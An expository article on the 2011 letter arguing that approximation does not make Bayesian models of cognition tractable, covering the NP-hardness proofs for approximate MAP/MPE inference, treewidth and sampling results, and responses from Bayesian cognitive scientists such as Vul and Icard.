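# Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij on why approximation does not make Bayesian inference tractable

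## What the 2011 letter argued

In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij published a short letter to the editor of *Cognitive Science* titled *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. It concerned theories that describe the mind as calculating probabilities. Critics had objected that the calculations would take any brain far too long, and defenders usually replied that the brain only approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued that this reply is not enough on its own, because the same models are in general also too hard to approximate.

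### Bayesian models around 2010

Bayesian inference means working out how probable hypotheses are given the evidence, by the rules of probability. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, gave the rule in its usual form. A learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability P(h) for each. After observing data d, the learner's probability for h becomes

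P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ under consideration. The result is the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the learner has taken the evidence into account. The term P(d | h), the likelihood, measures how well a hypothesis fits the data.

Psychologists found this rule useful for modelling many mental abilities. In one experiment that Griffiths and colleagues describe, people learned that horses, cows and dolphins share some property and then judged whether all mammals have it. A Bayesian model that arranged the animals in a family tree matched people's answers better than one that placed them in a two-dimensional space. When the questions concerned American cities, the spatial model did better. Other researchers built Bayesian models of vision, motor control, language learning and the way people guess each other's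 goals. In the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting, Kwisthout and colleagues counted one symposium and five papers on Bayesian methods in 2000, twelve papers in 2004, and more than a hundred papers and posters in 2010.

Most of these modellers worked within a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982, which separates three levels at which one can explain a mind. The computational level concerns which problem the mind solves, defined by which output belongs to which input. The algorithmic level concerns the steps that lead from input to output, and the hardware level concerns how the brain carries out those steps. Bayesian modellers start at the computational level by working out the ideal solution to a problem. They then, as Griffiths and colleagues put it, model mental processes as algorithms for approximating that solution. Approximation was therefore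 part of the programme from the outset.

### What makes a problem hard

Suppose a doctor is considering n possible conditions, each of which the patient either has or lacks. Any combination may be present, so there are 2^n joint diagnoses. Ten conditions give 1,024. A machine that checks a billion diagnoses a second would need about 13 days to check them all for 50 conditions, and about 4 × 10^13 years for 100, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

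These figures show that checking every joint diagnosis is impractical, but they don't prove that the problem is hard. If each of n conditions arises independently and produces only its own symptom, there are still 2^n joint diagnoses, but the doctor can find the best one by judging each condition separately. For a hundred conditions, that takes a hundred small judgements. A proof of hardness has to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of.

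Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time on every input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which take the machine above a thousandth of a second.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that fast. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up fewer than 45,000 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every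 problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Whether such algorithms exist is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Fortnow, like most of his colleagues, believes they do not. If he is right, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time on all inputs.

The words "on all inputs" matter because, as Fortnow remarks, even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on the problems people care about.

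The letter's abstract also overstates the consequences of NP-hardness. It explains "intractable" as requiring exponential time, but NP-hardness implies only that the time grows faster than any polynomial, provided that P ≠ NP. The letter's argument needs only this weaker property. The difference seemed academic until October 2026, when OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas, needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm beats that bound but is still far from polynomial time, and it brings nothing new for many other NP-hard problems. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a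 computer's memory.

The argument matters to psychologists because computational tractability constrains what minds can do. Van Rooij made this case in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), on the grounds that minds have limited resources. The constraint applies at Marr's computational level because NP-hardness is a property of the mapping from inputs to outputs. NP-hardness limits every algorithm that computes the mapping and every brain that runs the algorithm, so a modeller cannot avoid it by declining to commit to a mechanism.

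### The claims under attack

Kwisthout and colleagues took for granted that many Bayesian models are NP-hard, since critics and proponents both accept this. They complained that modellers were "quick to claim" that efficient approximation avoids the problem. As examples, they cited a 2006 article by Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alan Yuille on the conceptual foundations of probabilistic models of cognition, and *Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010), which is about how people learn categories.

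Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro acknowledged how much computation exact inference requires, pointing out that ten objects can be clustered in 115,975 ways. They proposed using Monte Carlo methods from statistics, which replace a full probability distribution with a set of samples from it. One such method, Gibbs sampling, starts with a guess for every variable, then repeatedly goes through the variables one by one, redrawing each based on the current values of the others. After a long enough run, the guesses behave like draws from the posterior. Sanborn and colleagues called this "a tractable way to perform probabilistic inference" and noted that such algorithms come arbitrarily close to the right answer given sufficient resources.

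That guarantee does not limit how long the algorithm must run. An algorithm can be certain to converge eventually and still need an astronomical number of steps on some inputs. In context, Sanborn and colleagues seem to have meant by "tractable" that the procedure never has to list all the hypotheses. This is true and useful, but it is a weaker claim than a complexity theorist would mean by the word, and much of the disagreement comes from this difference in usage.

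Kwisthout and colleagues argued that there was no mathematical foundation for claiming that intractable Bayesian models are tractable to approximate, and that in many cases such claims could be proved wrong. They also argued that modellers could already use tools from complexity theory to establish when their models are tractable.

### The example of the most probable explanation

To make the argument concrete they chose a computation that appears inside many Bayesian models, the most probable explanation, or MPE. Its input has three parts:

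- a set of hypotheses H, each true or false;
- a set of observations E;
- a knowledge structure K that encodes how observations, hypotheses and possibly some intermediate variables depend on one another.

K could be a Bayesian network, which defines a joint probability distribution through a graph of variables and their direct probabilistic dependencies. The output T assigns true or false to every hypothesis in H so that Pr(T(H) | E, K) is as large as possible. In the doctor's case, H contains the candidate conditions, E contains the symptoms and test results, and K is the medical knowledge that connects them. The output is the most probable joint diagnosis.

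This definition is slightly broader than the usual one because it includes intermediate variables. Strictly, MPE assigns a value to every unobserved variable. When some variables are neither observed nor to be explained, and the computation has to sum over them, the task is called MAP and is even harder.

Kwisthout and colleagues then cited three hardness results from computer science. Solomon Shimony showed in 1994 that computing the MPE exactly is NP-hard. Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi showed in 1998 that finding an assignment whose probability is close to the maximum is also NP-hard. So if the best diagnosis has a probability of 0.4, accepting one with a probability near 0.4 does not in general make the search tractable. The third result, which the letter also credits to Shimony, is that finding an assignment with a probability of at least q is NP-hard for any fixed q between 0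 and 1, even if q is far below the maximum. Lowering the required probability from 0.4 to 0.04 therefore does not make the search tractable in general either.

These theorems bear directly on the modellers' reply, since anyone who grants that NP-hardness makes exact MPE too hard must say the same of these approximate versions. The theorems cover answers that are nearly as probable as the best one, or probable enough, but not answers that merely resemble the best one or are likely to be it. Kwisthout and van Rooij later complained in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* that modellers often leave "approximation" undefined, and the letter itself spends only a few words on the term.

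### Why a fast program does not settle the matter

Kwisthout and colleagues conceded that their message may look counterintuitive to a modeller whose sampling program finishes in seconds and gives good answers. They explained that the modeller has defined the model for all inputs, including any set of hypotheses, any observations and any pattern of dependencies, but the program runs fast and performs well only on the inputs for which the computation was already tractable.

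The experiments that supported Bayesian models mostly used small, tidy inputs. Kwisthout and van Rooij mention a model that infers where an agent in a maze is heading from its path so far, and another that predicts a co-worker's next move in a joint task. Both do well, but this doesn't show how the same computation would perform with the hundreds of interacting beliefs that someone might bring to an ordinary conversation.

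One could object that NP-hardness describes the worst case, and that a theory of the mind need only cover the inputs that minds actually meet. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij would not disagree, but a modeller who makes this objection has replaced the general model with a narrower one and must specify which inputs it covers.

### The remedy

The letter therefore proposed that modellers should state which restriction on the inputs they assume, and then prove that it makes the computation tractable. They can do this with parameterized complexity theory, which describes how running time depends on particular properties of the input as well as on its overall size. Kwisthout and colleagues gave the example of computing the MPE, which is tractable if the underlying Bayesian network has bounded treewidth, meaning roughly that its connections are mostly local. If a modeller has psychological or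 ecological grounds for assuming such a network, the intractability objection no longer applies, and approximation algorithms can also work. The model no longer covers every possible input, but it can still be exact.

Kwisthout and van Rooij later turned the advice into four requirements for anyone who claims that approximation makes a Bayesian model tractable. The modeller should define precisely what counts as an approximation. If that approximate problem is itself NP-hard, the modeller should name the properties of the input that are limited in situations where people perform well, prove that the problem becomes tractable under those limits, and give arguments or evidence that the limits hold. Only the proof is a mathematical task. Whether people's beliefs form networks of low treewidth is an empirical question that is hard to test.

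In 2011, van Rooij and colleagues found that in one Bayesian model of communication, a listener can tractably infer a speaker's intention when the most probable goal has a fairly high probability and the speaker has few goals besides the communicative ones. This result doesn't cover speakers with many goals at once, so psychologists could look for signs that listeners struggle in those cases. Kwisthout and van Rooij argued that modellers who dismiss intractability miss the chance to predict when human inference should break down. In 2019 van Rooij, Mark Blokpoel, Kwisthout and Wareham expanded the method into a textbook, *Cognition and Intractability*.

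### Between the critics and the modellers

Kwisthout and colleagues argued that approximation by itself cannot guarantee tractability. They agreed that human minds probably run many kinds of inexact, quick-and-dirty algorithms, and they did not deny that those algorithms approximate Bayesian computations. They said more than once that they were not attacking Bayesian psychology. They also wrote that they saw great potential in Bayesian models and believed that modellers could make them tractable.

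In later slides, Kwisthout divided attitudes to intractability into pessimist, optimist and realist. Pessimists such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators treat the amount of computation Bayesian inference requires as evidence against the idea that people perform it. They propose that people use simple rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information. Optimists are modellers who expect approximation to solve the problem. Realists, including Kwisthout, accept the hardness theorems but keep the Bayesian models, and look for conditions under which the two are compatible. This position is demanding because it requires a new proof for each model and each set of assumptions.

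The letter closes with a call to start thinking seriously about how these models scale to real-world situations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij thought the time was right because Bayesian modelling had become an accepted framework, and they asked its practitioners to be as rigorous about claims of tractability as they already were about probability and statistics.

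## Mathematical proofs: when approximate inference is hard and when it is not

The hardness theorems behind the letter are all proved by a method called reduction. The prover translates a logic problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly into a Bayesian network, so that anyone who could find a good enough explanation in the network could also solve the logic problem. A simple reduction can start from a device that Kwisthout (2015) used in one of his proofs in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*.

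### A logic problem inside a network

Let F be a formula that joins n true-or-false variables, X1 to Xn, with AND, OR and NOT. F is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. Kwisthout's running example is (NOT X1) AND (X2 OR NOT X3), which three of the eight possible assignments satisfy. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-hard in general, and 3-SAT is a special case of this problem.

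The proof turns F into a network by treating each of X1 to Xn as a fair coin flip. It adds one variable per logical operator, with a probability table of zeros and ones that copies the operator's truth table. It also adds a switch, X0, and a final variable V that is true exactly when "not X0, or F" is true. V can always be true, whatever F is, because it is true whenever X0 is false. But if someone observes V to be true, X0 can be true only together with an assignment that satisfies F.

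X0 has a prior probability of 0.99 of being true. Each assignment that satisfies F with X0 true has a prior probability of 0.99 × 2^(−n), and each assignment with X0 false has 0.01 × 2^(−n). The observation rules out all other assignments but doesn't change the 99 to 1 ratio between these two probabilities. In the example, three explanations have a posterior probability of about 0.325 each, and eight have about 0.003 each.

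Suppose an algorithm always returns an explanation whose probability is within a factor of 50 of the best. If F is satisfiable, the explanation must have X0 true, since the alternatives are 99 times less probable than the best. If F is not satisfiable, X0 cannot be true. So we can tell whether F is satisfiable from the value of X0 in the answer. Constructing the network takes polynomial time, so if the algorithm also ran in polynomial time, P would equal NP. The same argument works for larger factors if the prior odds on X0 are raised. For a factor of a million, odds of two million to one are enough.

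### Estimates and samples

Many modellers want the posterior rather than a single best explanation. A different prior makes this hard too. Let X0 be false with probability 2^(−2n), and let s be the number of assignments that satisfy F. After the observation, the odds in favour of X0 being true are

s × 2^(−n) × (1 − 2^(−2n)) / 2^(−2n) = s × (2^n − 2^(−n)).

If F is unsatisfiable, s is 0 and the posterior probability that X0 is true is exactly 0. If F has at least one solution, that probability is at least 1 − 2^(−n), which is above 0.999999 for 20 variables. An estimate that is off by as much as 0.4 is still enough to distinguish the two cases. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved a theorem of this kind in 1993. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for estimating a probability given evidence can guarantee an error below any fixed bound smaller than 1/2. An algorithm that ignores the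 problem and always answers 1/2 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2. Their result holds even with a single observed variable.

One exact sample from the posterior would also be enough. If F is satisfiable, the sample almost certainly has X0 true, in which case it contains a solution to F that anyone can check.

Gibbs sampling, one of the methods Sanborn and colleagues proposed, can take exponentially many passes to find the right answer. Suppose F has exactly one solution, and the sampler starts with X0 false, redraws the coin flips and the switch in turn, and computes the operators from them. While X0 is false, the observation doesn't constrain the coin flips, so each pass redraws them at random. X0 can become true only when the flips land on the solution, which happens about once in 2^n passes. With 50 variables, that takes around 10^15 passes. Until then every sample has X0 false,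 so a modeller would see a stable answer even though the true posterior probability that X0 is false is below 10^(−15).

### Four notions of approximation

Kwisthout distinguishes four meanings of "approximating the best explanation" and argues that approximation is intractable in general under each. The table lists the restrictions under which the problem stays hard. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it.

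| Notion | What the algorithm must return | Still hard with | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-approximation | An explanation nearly as probable as the best, by difference or by ratio | Two values per variable; at most two parents (difference) or three (ratio) | P ≠ NP |
| Structure-approximation | An explanation that differs from the best in at most d variables | Three values, three parents | P ≠ NP |
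| Rank-approximation | One of the m most probable explanations | Two values, two parents | P ≠ NP |
| Expectation-approximation | An explanation that is likely to be the best, with no promise about its quality if it is not | Two values, two parents | NP is not contained in BPP |

An explanation can be close to the most probable one in value, meaning its probability, without being close in structure, meaning the values it assigns to variables, and vice versa. The second most probable explanation may look nothing like the best, and one that differs from the best in a single variable may be extremely improbable. A doctor who needs to know which organ is failing needs an explanation that is close in structure, but closeness in value is enough for someone betting on a diagnosis.

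The switch also helps to explain the other entries. For structure, we can attach ten variables that copy X0 to the network with the 2^(−2n) prior and ask only about those ten. The best explanation makes all ten true if F is satisfiable and all ten false if it is not, so the majority value in any answer with at least six correct values shows whether F is satisfiable. Kwisthout cites his own stronger theorem from 2013, that guaranteeing agreement with the best explanation in even one variable is NP-hard. For rank, we can return to the 0.99 prior and add an unconnected variable with m equally probable values. Every explanation then has m equally probable versions, so if F is satisfiable, all of the top m have X0 true. Kwisthout's proof uses the same trick, but adds coins biased by different amounts instead of a variable with equally probable values.

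Expectation-approximation is the notion closest to what samplers do. Any sampler that converges in the long run becomes a candidate if it is stopped after polynomially many steps and the best answer so far is taken. Because such algorithms use chance, this hardness result rests on a different assumption from the others, namely that NP is not contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with an error probability safely below 1/2, so that repeating the run and taking a majority vote makes the answer reliable. If the algorithm's advantage over a coin toss shrinks exponentially with the input size, the vote needs exponentially many runs. A polynomial-time expectation-approximation of the best explanation, with error safely below 1/2, would put all of NP inside BPP. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that BPP equals P, and if so, such an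 approximation would also imply P = NP.

The letter's citation of Shimony (1994) needs care. Kwisthout and colleagues cited it for the theorem that it is hard to find an explanation whose probability reaches a fixed threshold. For a similar result, the 2015 paper cites a 2011 article by Kwisthout, where the threshold applies to the joint probability of the explanation and the evidence, not to the probability of the explanation given the evidence. The two can differ enormously when the evidence is surprising.

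### Explaining everything or only some things

The letter's definition of MPE allows intermediate variables, so its task is strictly speaking MAP. The two tasks can have different answers as well as different difficulty. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two diseases. The first has a posterior probability of 0.6, spread evenly over ten states of some hidden chemical process. The second has 0.4, all in one state. MPE must specify the hidden state too, so it picks the second disease, whose single state has probability 0.4, while each of the first disease's states has only 0.06. MAP sums over the hidden states and picks the first disease.

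To solve MAP, an algorithm must search over explanations and, for each one, sum over the variables that the explanation leaves out. Either part can be intractable by itself. Cassio de Campos showed in 2011 that MAP remains NP-hard even when every variable has only two values and the network is a tree, ignoring the direction of its arrows.

This affects the remedy in the letter. Low treewidth makes MPE tractable in the strict sense if each variable has few possible values, but it is not enough for the problem as the letter defined it. Kwisthout lists three conditions that together make MAP tractable: low treewidth, few values per variable and a best explanation with a high probability.

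### Treewidth and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The treewidth of a Bayesian network depends on the undirected graph formed by connecting any two variables that share a child and dropping the arrows. This graph can be covered with overlapping groups of variables, arranged as a tree, so that every connected pair appears together in some group and the groups containing any one variable form an unbroken part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group, minus one, in the arrangement that makes the largest group as small as possible.

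An exact algorithm can work through the tree one group at a time, listing every combination of values within a group and passing a summary to the next. With two-valued variables, a chain of a hundred variables has treewidth 1 and needs tables of only four entries. At treewidth 20, a table has about two million entries, which a laptop can handle. If all hundred variables are directly connected, the algorithm must list 2^100 combinations. A network can have high treewidth even when each variable has few connections. The hardness results in the table hold for networks in which no variable has more than two or three parents, so they can still apply to a model in which each belief depends on only a few others.

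Is low treewidth also necessary? In 2010 Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag proved that it is for exact inference, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds. More precisely, they proved that ETH fails if some algorithm handles every network in time

f(G) × N^(o(t / log t)),

where G is the network's undirected graph, f is any computable function, N is the size of the network's description and t is its treewidth. The exponent on N must therefore grow almost in proportion to the treewidth. Kwisthout extended this in 2015 to MAP and to its value-, structure- and rank-approximations. These proofs never excluded special-purpose algorithms that exploit some other feature of a network.

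These results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was refuted in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT, with n variables and m clauses, in time (n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, and an internal Claude model found the core of that proof without human input. A fast general algorithm for high-treewidth networks would still imply that ETH is false, but that is no longer a reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists. The refutations don't show that one exists either, because, as Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity, the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false.

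Some of those consequences already have new proofs. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses a weaker assumption to prove several bounds that previously depended on ETH. That assumption implies, among other things, that finding a group of k mutually connected points in a network is not fixed-parameter tractable. The 2010 and 2015 treewidth proofs, as published, depend on ETH and need a new argument before anyone can rely on them.

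The NP-hardness results still hold. The reduction with the switch and the theorems in the table assume only that P ≠ NP, except for one theorem that assumes NP is not contained in BPP. Little has changed in practice either. If we ignore the hidden constant and use base-2 logarithms, the factor log log n / √log n is still about 0.97 for a million variables, so the new exponent is barely smaller than n. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search method that existing 3-SAT programs use.

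The letter equated NP-hard with exponential, as did van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), who wrote in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* that every algorithm for an NP-hard function needs time that grows exponentially with the input. 3-SAT is now a counterexample, as are several related problems, including some listed in *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), such as finding the largest set of unconnected points in a network. The speed-up applies to another problem only if one can translate that problem into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. This is not automatic for MPE, because MPE maximises a product over the whole assignment.

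### Where approximation does help

When there is no evidence, approximation makes the common task of estimating an outcome's probability tractable. Computing that probability exactly is intractable in general, but forward sampling can approximate it. Each run starts with the variables that have no parents, draws a value for each, and then follows the arrows, drawing values until every variable has one. The share of runs that produce the outcome estimates its probability. About 26,500 runs bring the estimate within 0.01 of the true probability with 99% confidence, regardless of the network's size or structure.

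That guarantee concerns the absolute error. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bound on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, because such an algorithm could determine whether the probability is exactly zero, and so whether a formula is satisfiable.

When there is evidence, the simplest method is to discard every run that contradicts it, so the number of runs needed depends on how probable the evidence was in advance. If that probability was 0.1, about one run in ten is kept. With thirty independent observations, each with probability one half, about one run in a billion is kept. In the network with the 2^(−2n) prior and a single solution, about one run in 2^n is kept, which is why the method fails there.

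In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby proved that a randomised algorithm can efficiently approximate probabilities in networks without extreme conditional probabilities, meaning ones arbitrarily close to 0. The algorithm is a variant of likelihood weighting, which fixes the observed variables at their observed values, samples the rest, and weights each run by how well it predicts the observations. If an observation's probability always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, that observation can make one run outweigh another by at most a factor of nine, so no small group of runs can dominate the estimate. With twenty such observations, however, the factor could reach 9^20, or about 10^19. Kwisthout's 2016 survey of these results, *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, therefore includes a small number of observed variables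 among the conditions. The theorem does not cover the networks in the reductions because they contain strict logical rules, as a good deal of human knowledge arguably does too.

The theorem applies to estimating probabilities, not to finding the best explanation. In 2000, Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi showed in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding the best explanation, exactly or approximately, remains NP-hard when all probabilities are bounded away from 0. An explanation's probability is a product over many variables, so many factors that each slightly favor one explanation can together make it far more probable than another.

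Kwisthout's 2015 paper offers a more hopeful result for expectation-approximation. If the best explanation is probable enough, sampling can find it even in a network of high treewidth. When one value of a two-valued variable has a probability of 0.9, fifteen samples are enough to identify it with at most a 1% chance of error. At 0.51 it takes about 23,000 samples, and the number grows without limit as the probability approaches one half. But Kwisthout proved this only for a very restricted version of MAP, with a single two-valued hypothesis variable that has no outgoing arrows, and with no evidence. He reports that he did not find such an algorithm for MAP in general.

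The absence of evidence is essential here. In the network with the 2^(−2n) prior, the correct value of X0 has a posterior probability of almost 1, yet finding it is as hard as deciding whether F is satisfiable. A value this probable is easy to recognise in a set of posterior samples, but the samples may be hard to obtain.

All these hardness theorems concern the worst case, so they do not show how often hard inputs occur. Their proofs use networks built as logic circuits, which nobody would use to model a patient or a conversation. Park (2002), in *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods*, combined local search with an approximate method for computing probabilities and obtained accurate MAP estimates in many of his experiments. His method could run on networks too complex even for exact MPE. These results are compatible with NP-hardness, but they do not guarantee accurate estimates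 on other networks.

Kwisthout's 2016 survey suggests conditions that might guarantee that approximate inference is tractable. They concern how improbable the evidence is, how many variables are observed, how extreme the conditional probabilities are and how much error is acceptable. These conditions differ notably from low treewidth, the classic condition for exact inference. A modeller who believes that the brain infers by sampling could therefore defend a network of high treewidth, but would have to show that people's evidence and beliefs meet conditions of this kind.

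## Human behaviour and cognitive models: how Bayesian cognitive scientists have answered

Bayesian modellers do not seem to have published a formal reply to the letter. The closest thing to one is *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), which cites the letter as a challenge their programme had to meet. Two of its co-authors, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, had each helped write one of the articles the letter criticised. The paper cites the letter for the view that cognition cannot be Bayesian inference and that the brain must rely on heuristics instead, but Kwisthout and colleagues had not argued this. The other answers below address the general charge of intractability, and the oldest predates the letter by a decade.

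### Behaving as if one had done the calculation

In 2000 the psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford conceded that rational theories of the mind typically call for intractable calculations, but denied that people have to carry them out. They argued that people need algorithms that work, not the calculations that would show why they work, just as birds can fly without knowing the aerodynamics that explains their flight. In 2003 they and two colleagues compared this to economics, where people at best act "as if" they made rational calculations. If Bayesian models are understood only in this sense, they wrote, worries about computational complexity disappear.

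In their article on "as if" explanations, van Rooij and colleagues examined five possible meanings of the phrase and concluded that none removes the problem of intractability.

The mind could produce the Bayesian answer without computing it, as a wing produces lift, only if some physical process solved NP-hard problems efficiently, and nobody knows of one. Some researchers have claimed that soap bubbles do this when they settle into a short network connecting several points, or that proteins do when they fold, but neither claim has held up. NP-hardness limits unconscious algorithms too, so it makes no difference if the mind computes the answer unconsciously, in something like a neural network.

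Evolution or childhood learning might have done the computation in advance. If this means that evolution selected the function people compute, they still have to compute it for each new input. If it means that people look up stored answers, the problem goes away, but a table of the best response to every combination of 100 yes-or-no observations would need about 10^30 entries. People also understand sentences and scenes that neither they nor their ancestors ever encountered.

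The phrase might instead mean that people use rules of thumb that usually give the Bayesian answer. Van Rooij and colleagues objected that the theory then makes two conflicting predictions wherever the rule and the Bayesian function give different answers. If people follow the rule, the function it computes is the right description of what they do. The hardness theorems count against the remaining possibility, approximation with a guaranteed limit on the error.

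The objection to rules of thumb is the most open to dispute. A modeller could say that the Bayesian function was meant only to explain why the rule is a good one to have, not to predict every response. Van Rooij and colleagues leave some room for this answer, because they distinguish explaining why a mental capacity is as it is from describing what it does, and they accept that an intractable function can serve as a working hypothesis. But a modeller who gives this answer also gives up the claim that the function describes what people do with hard inputs.

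They also offered a reading of "as if" that they consider sound. On this reading, people compute a tractable function that agrees with the Bayesian one across the normal range of inputs, much as birds fly well in normal winds but not in every storm. Outside that range the two functions must differ, so an experimenter who knew its limits could test for the difference.

### One sample may be enough

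Vul and colleagues started from a difference between group and individual behaviour. In an earlier experiment, more than 100 people had learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified new ones. The proportion who put each object in a given category closely matched a Bayesian model that averages over all possible sorting rules. But each person's answers to seven test objects looked as if that person had adopted only one or a few rules, with the more probable rules turning up more often. Similarly, when people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median guess was close to the Bayesian prediction, and the spread of guesses resembled the whole posterior distribution.

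This is what one would see if each person drew a sample or two from the posterior and acted on it. Statisticians often use hundreds or thousands of samples, so Vul and colleagues calculated how much a person would lose by using so few. Suppose someone must choose between two options, and the better one is correct with posterior probability p. An ideal agent picks it and is right with probability p. An agent that draws k samples and follows the majority picks the better option with some probability q, and is right with probability

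qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

With one sample, q equals p. The loss is then greatest at p = 0.75, where the agent is right 62.5% of the time instead of 75%. If all values of p between 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, guessing gives 50% correct answers and the full posterior gives 75%. One sample gives 66.7%, which is two thirds of the possible gain, and three samples give 70%.

Samples also take time. If drawing one takes as long as acting, and mistakes carry no penalty, the best policy is to guess without sampling. In 100 seconds, a guesser can make 100 one-second decisions and get about 50 right, while someone who draws one sample before each decision can make only 50 and get about 33 right. When the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer, Vul and colleagues found that drawing a single sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

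Vul and colleagues predicted that people would draw more samples when more was at stake, and tested this on 25 published experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which option would pay off. People in these experiments often choose an option that pays 70% of the time on roughly 70% of trials, although they would earn more by choosing it every time. Drawing one sample per decision would produce this pattern. The estimated number of samples rose with the stakes across experiments, with a correlation of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). However, Vul and colleagues inferred the number of samples from how consistently people chose the better option, so anything else that made people more consistent when more money was involved would give the same result.

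A spread of guesses that matches the posterior need not come from sampling. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei pointed out in 2008 that each participant might simply remember a few cakes, different from those the others remember. Against this, Vul and colleagues cite evidence that two guesses by the same person are less alike when more time passes between them. This suggests that people forget an earlier sample rather than hold a fixed belief of their own.

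Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* describes how Falk Lieder and colleagues modelled anchoring in 2018. Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to stay close to an arbitrary number that people have just seen. In the model, that number is the starting point of a sampler that moves step by step towards the posterior. People who are hurried or distracted stop the sampler earlier, which would explain why their anchoring is stronger. Explaining a pattern of errors like this is better evidence for a particular process than matching an average is. But the explanation also suggests that people often act before their samples represent the posterior, whereas the calculations in *One and Done?* assume that every sample comes from exactly the posterior.

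The reply to the letter falls short on that assumption. Vul and colleagues have a good argument that people need few samples, but drawing even one exact sample is intractable in general, as in the logic network with the 2^(−2n) prior. They acknowledge that a sampler may need many steps to produce one, and expect this to be "a rather slow process". Yet elsewhere they suggest that considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds.

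Experiments as small as the baking-time task cannot show how human inference scales. That task involves only one unknown quantity, so even exact inference is easy. To measure scaling, experimenters would have to give people progressively larger problems, vary properties such as treewidth separately from size, and record how speed and accuracy change.

### Charging for the computation

If people only approximate Bayesian inference, they may not count as rational by Bayesian standards. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?*, thinks the mind does not approximate Bayesian rationality on any reasonable understanding of approximation. A different response is to change the standard, so that a mind is rational if it makes the best use of limited time and memory.

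Icard (2014), in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, made this precise by scoring a program on the reward it can expect from its decisions minus an expected penalty for the computation it uses. He objected that Vul and colleagues had compared samplers only with other samplers, so they had not shown that sampling beats other methods. In one of his simulations, agents saw a series of objects and then guessed a hidden feature of a new one. After 30 objects, an agent that counted features, and guessed at random when an object was unfamiliar, was right 65.4% of the time. Samplers that kept track of one, two or five possible groupings of the objects were right between 62.5% and 64.2% of the time. A sampler with ten groupings reached 66.2%, but the penalty for its extra computation could easily outweigh that small gain.

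So the best program may look nothing like Bayesian inference. Icard gives the example of estimating a position from a noisy reading x, where the Bayesian answer has the form a + bx. An agent that learns a and b by trial and error eventually does as well as one that knows the probabilities, though this took about 100,000 trials in his simulation. It never needs to represent a prior or a likelihood. This is a simple case of amortised inference, in which extensive training reduces the computation needed for later answers.

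He also tested agents that decide how many samples to draw. Across 100,000 random decisions with payoffs of up to 100, the best fixed policies, always drawing two samples or always drawing three, earned 67.4 on average. An agent that first checked how much each sample would reduce its payoff, and then chose how many to draw, earned 68.5, even after a deduction equal to one extra sample for making that choice. These samples were perfect too, so the simulation does not show how to obtain them.

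This standard avoids one of the letter's objections, because it doesn't require the answer to be close to the Bayesian one. But the best use of limited resources can itself be hard to find. Suppose an agent in the earlier logic network, with V observed to be true, is rewarded for naming the correct value of X0. It has only two programs to choose from, one that always answers "true" and one that always answers "false", and both need almost no computation. "True" is almost certain to be right if the formula has a solution, and "false" is certain to be right if it has none. Choosing the better program therefore means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard.

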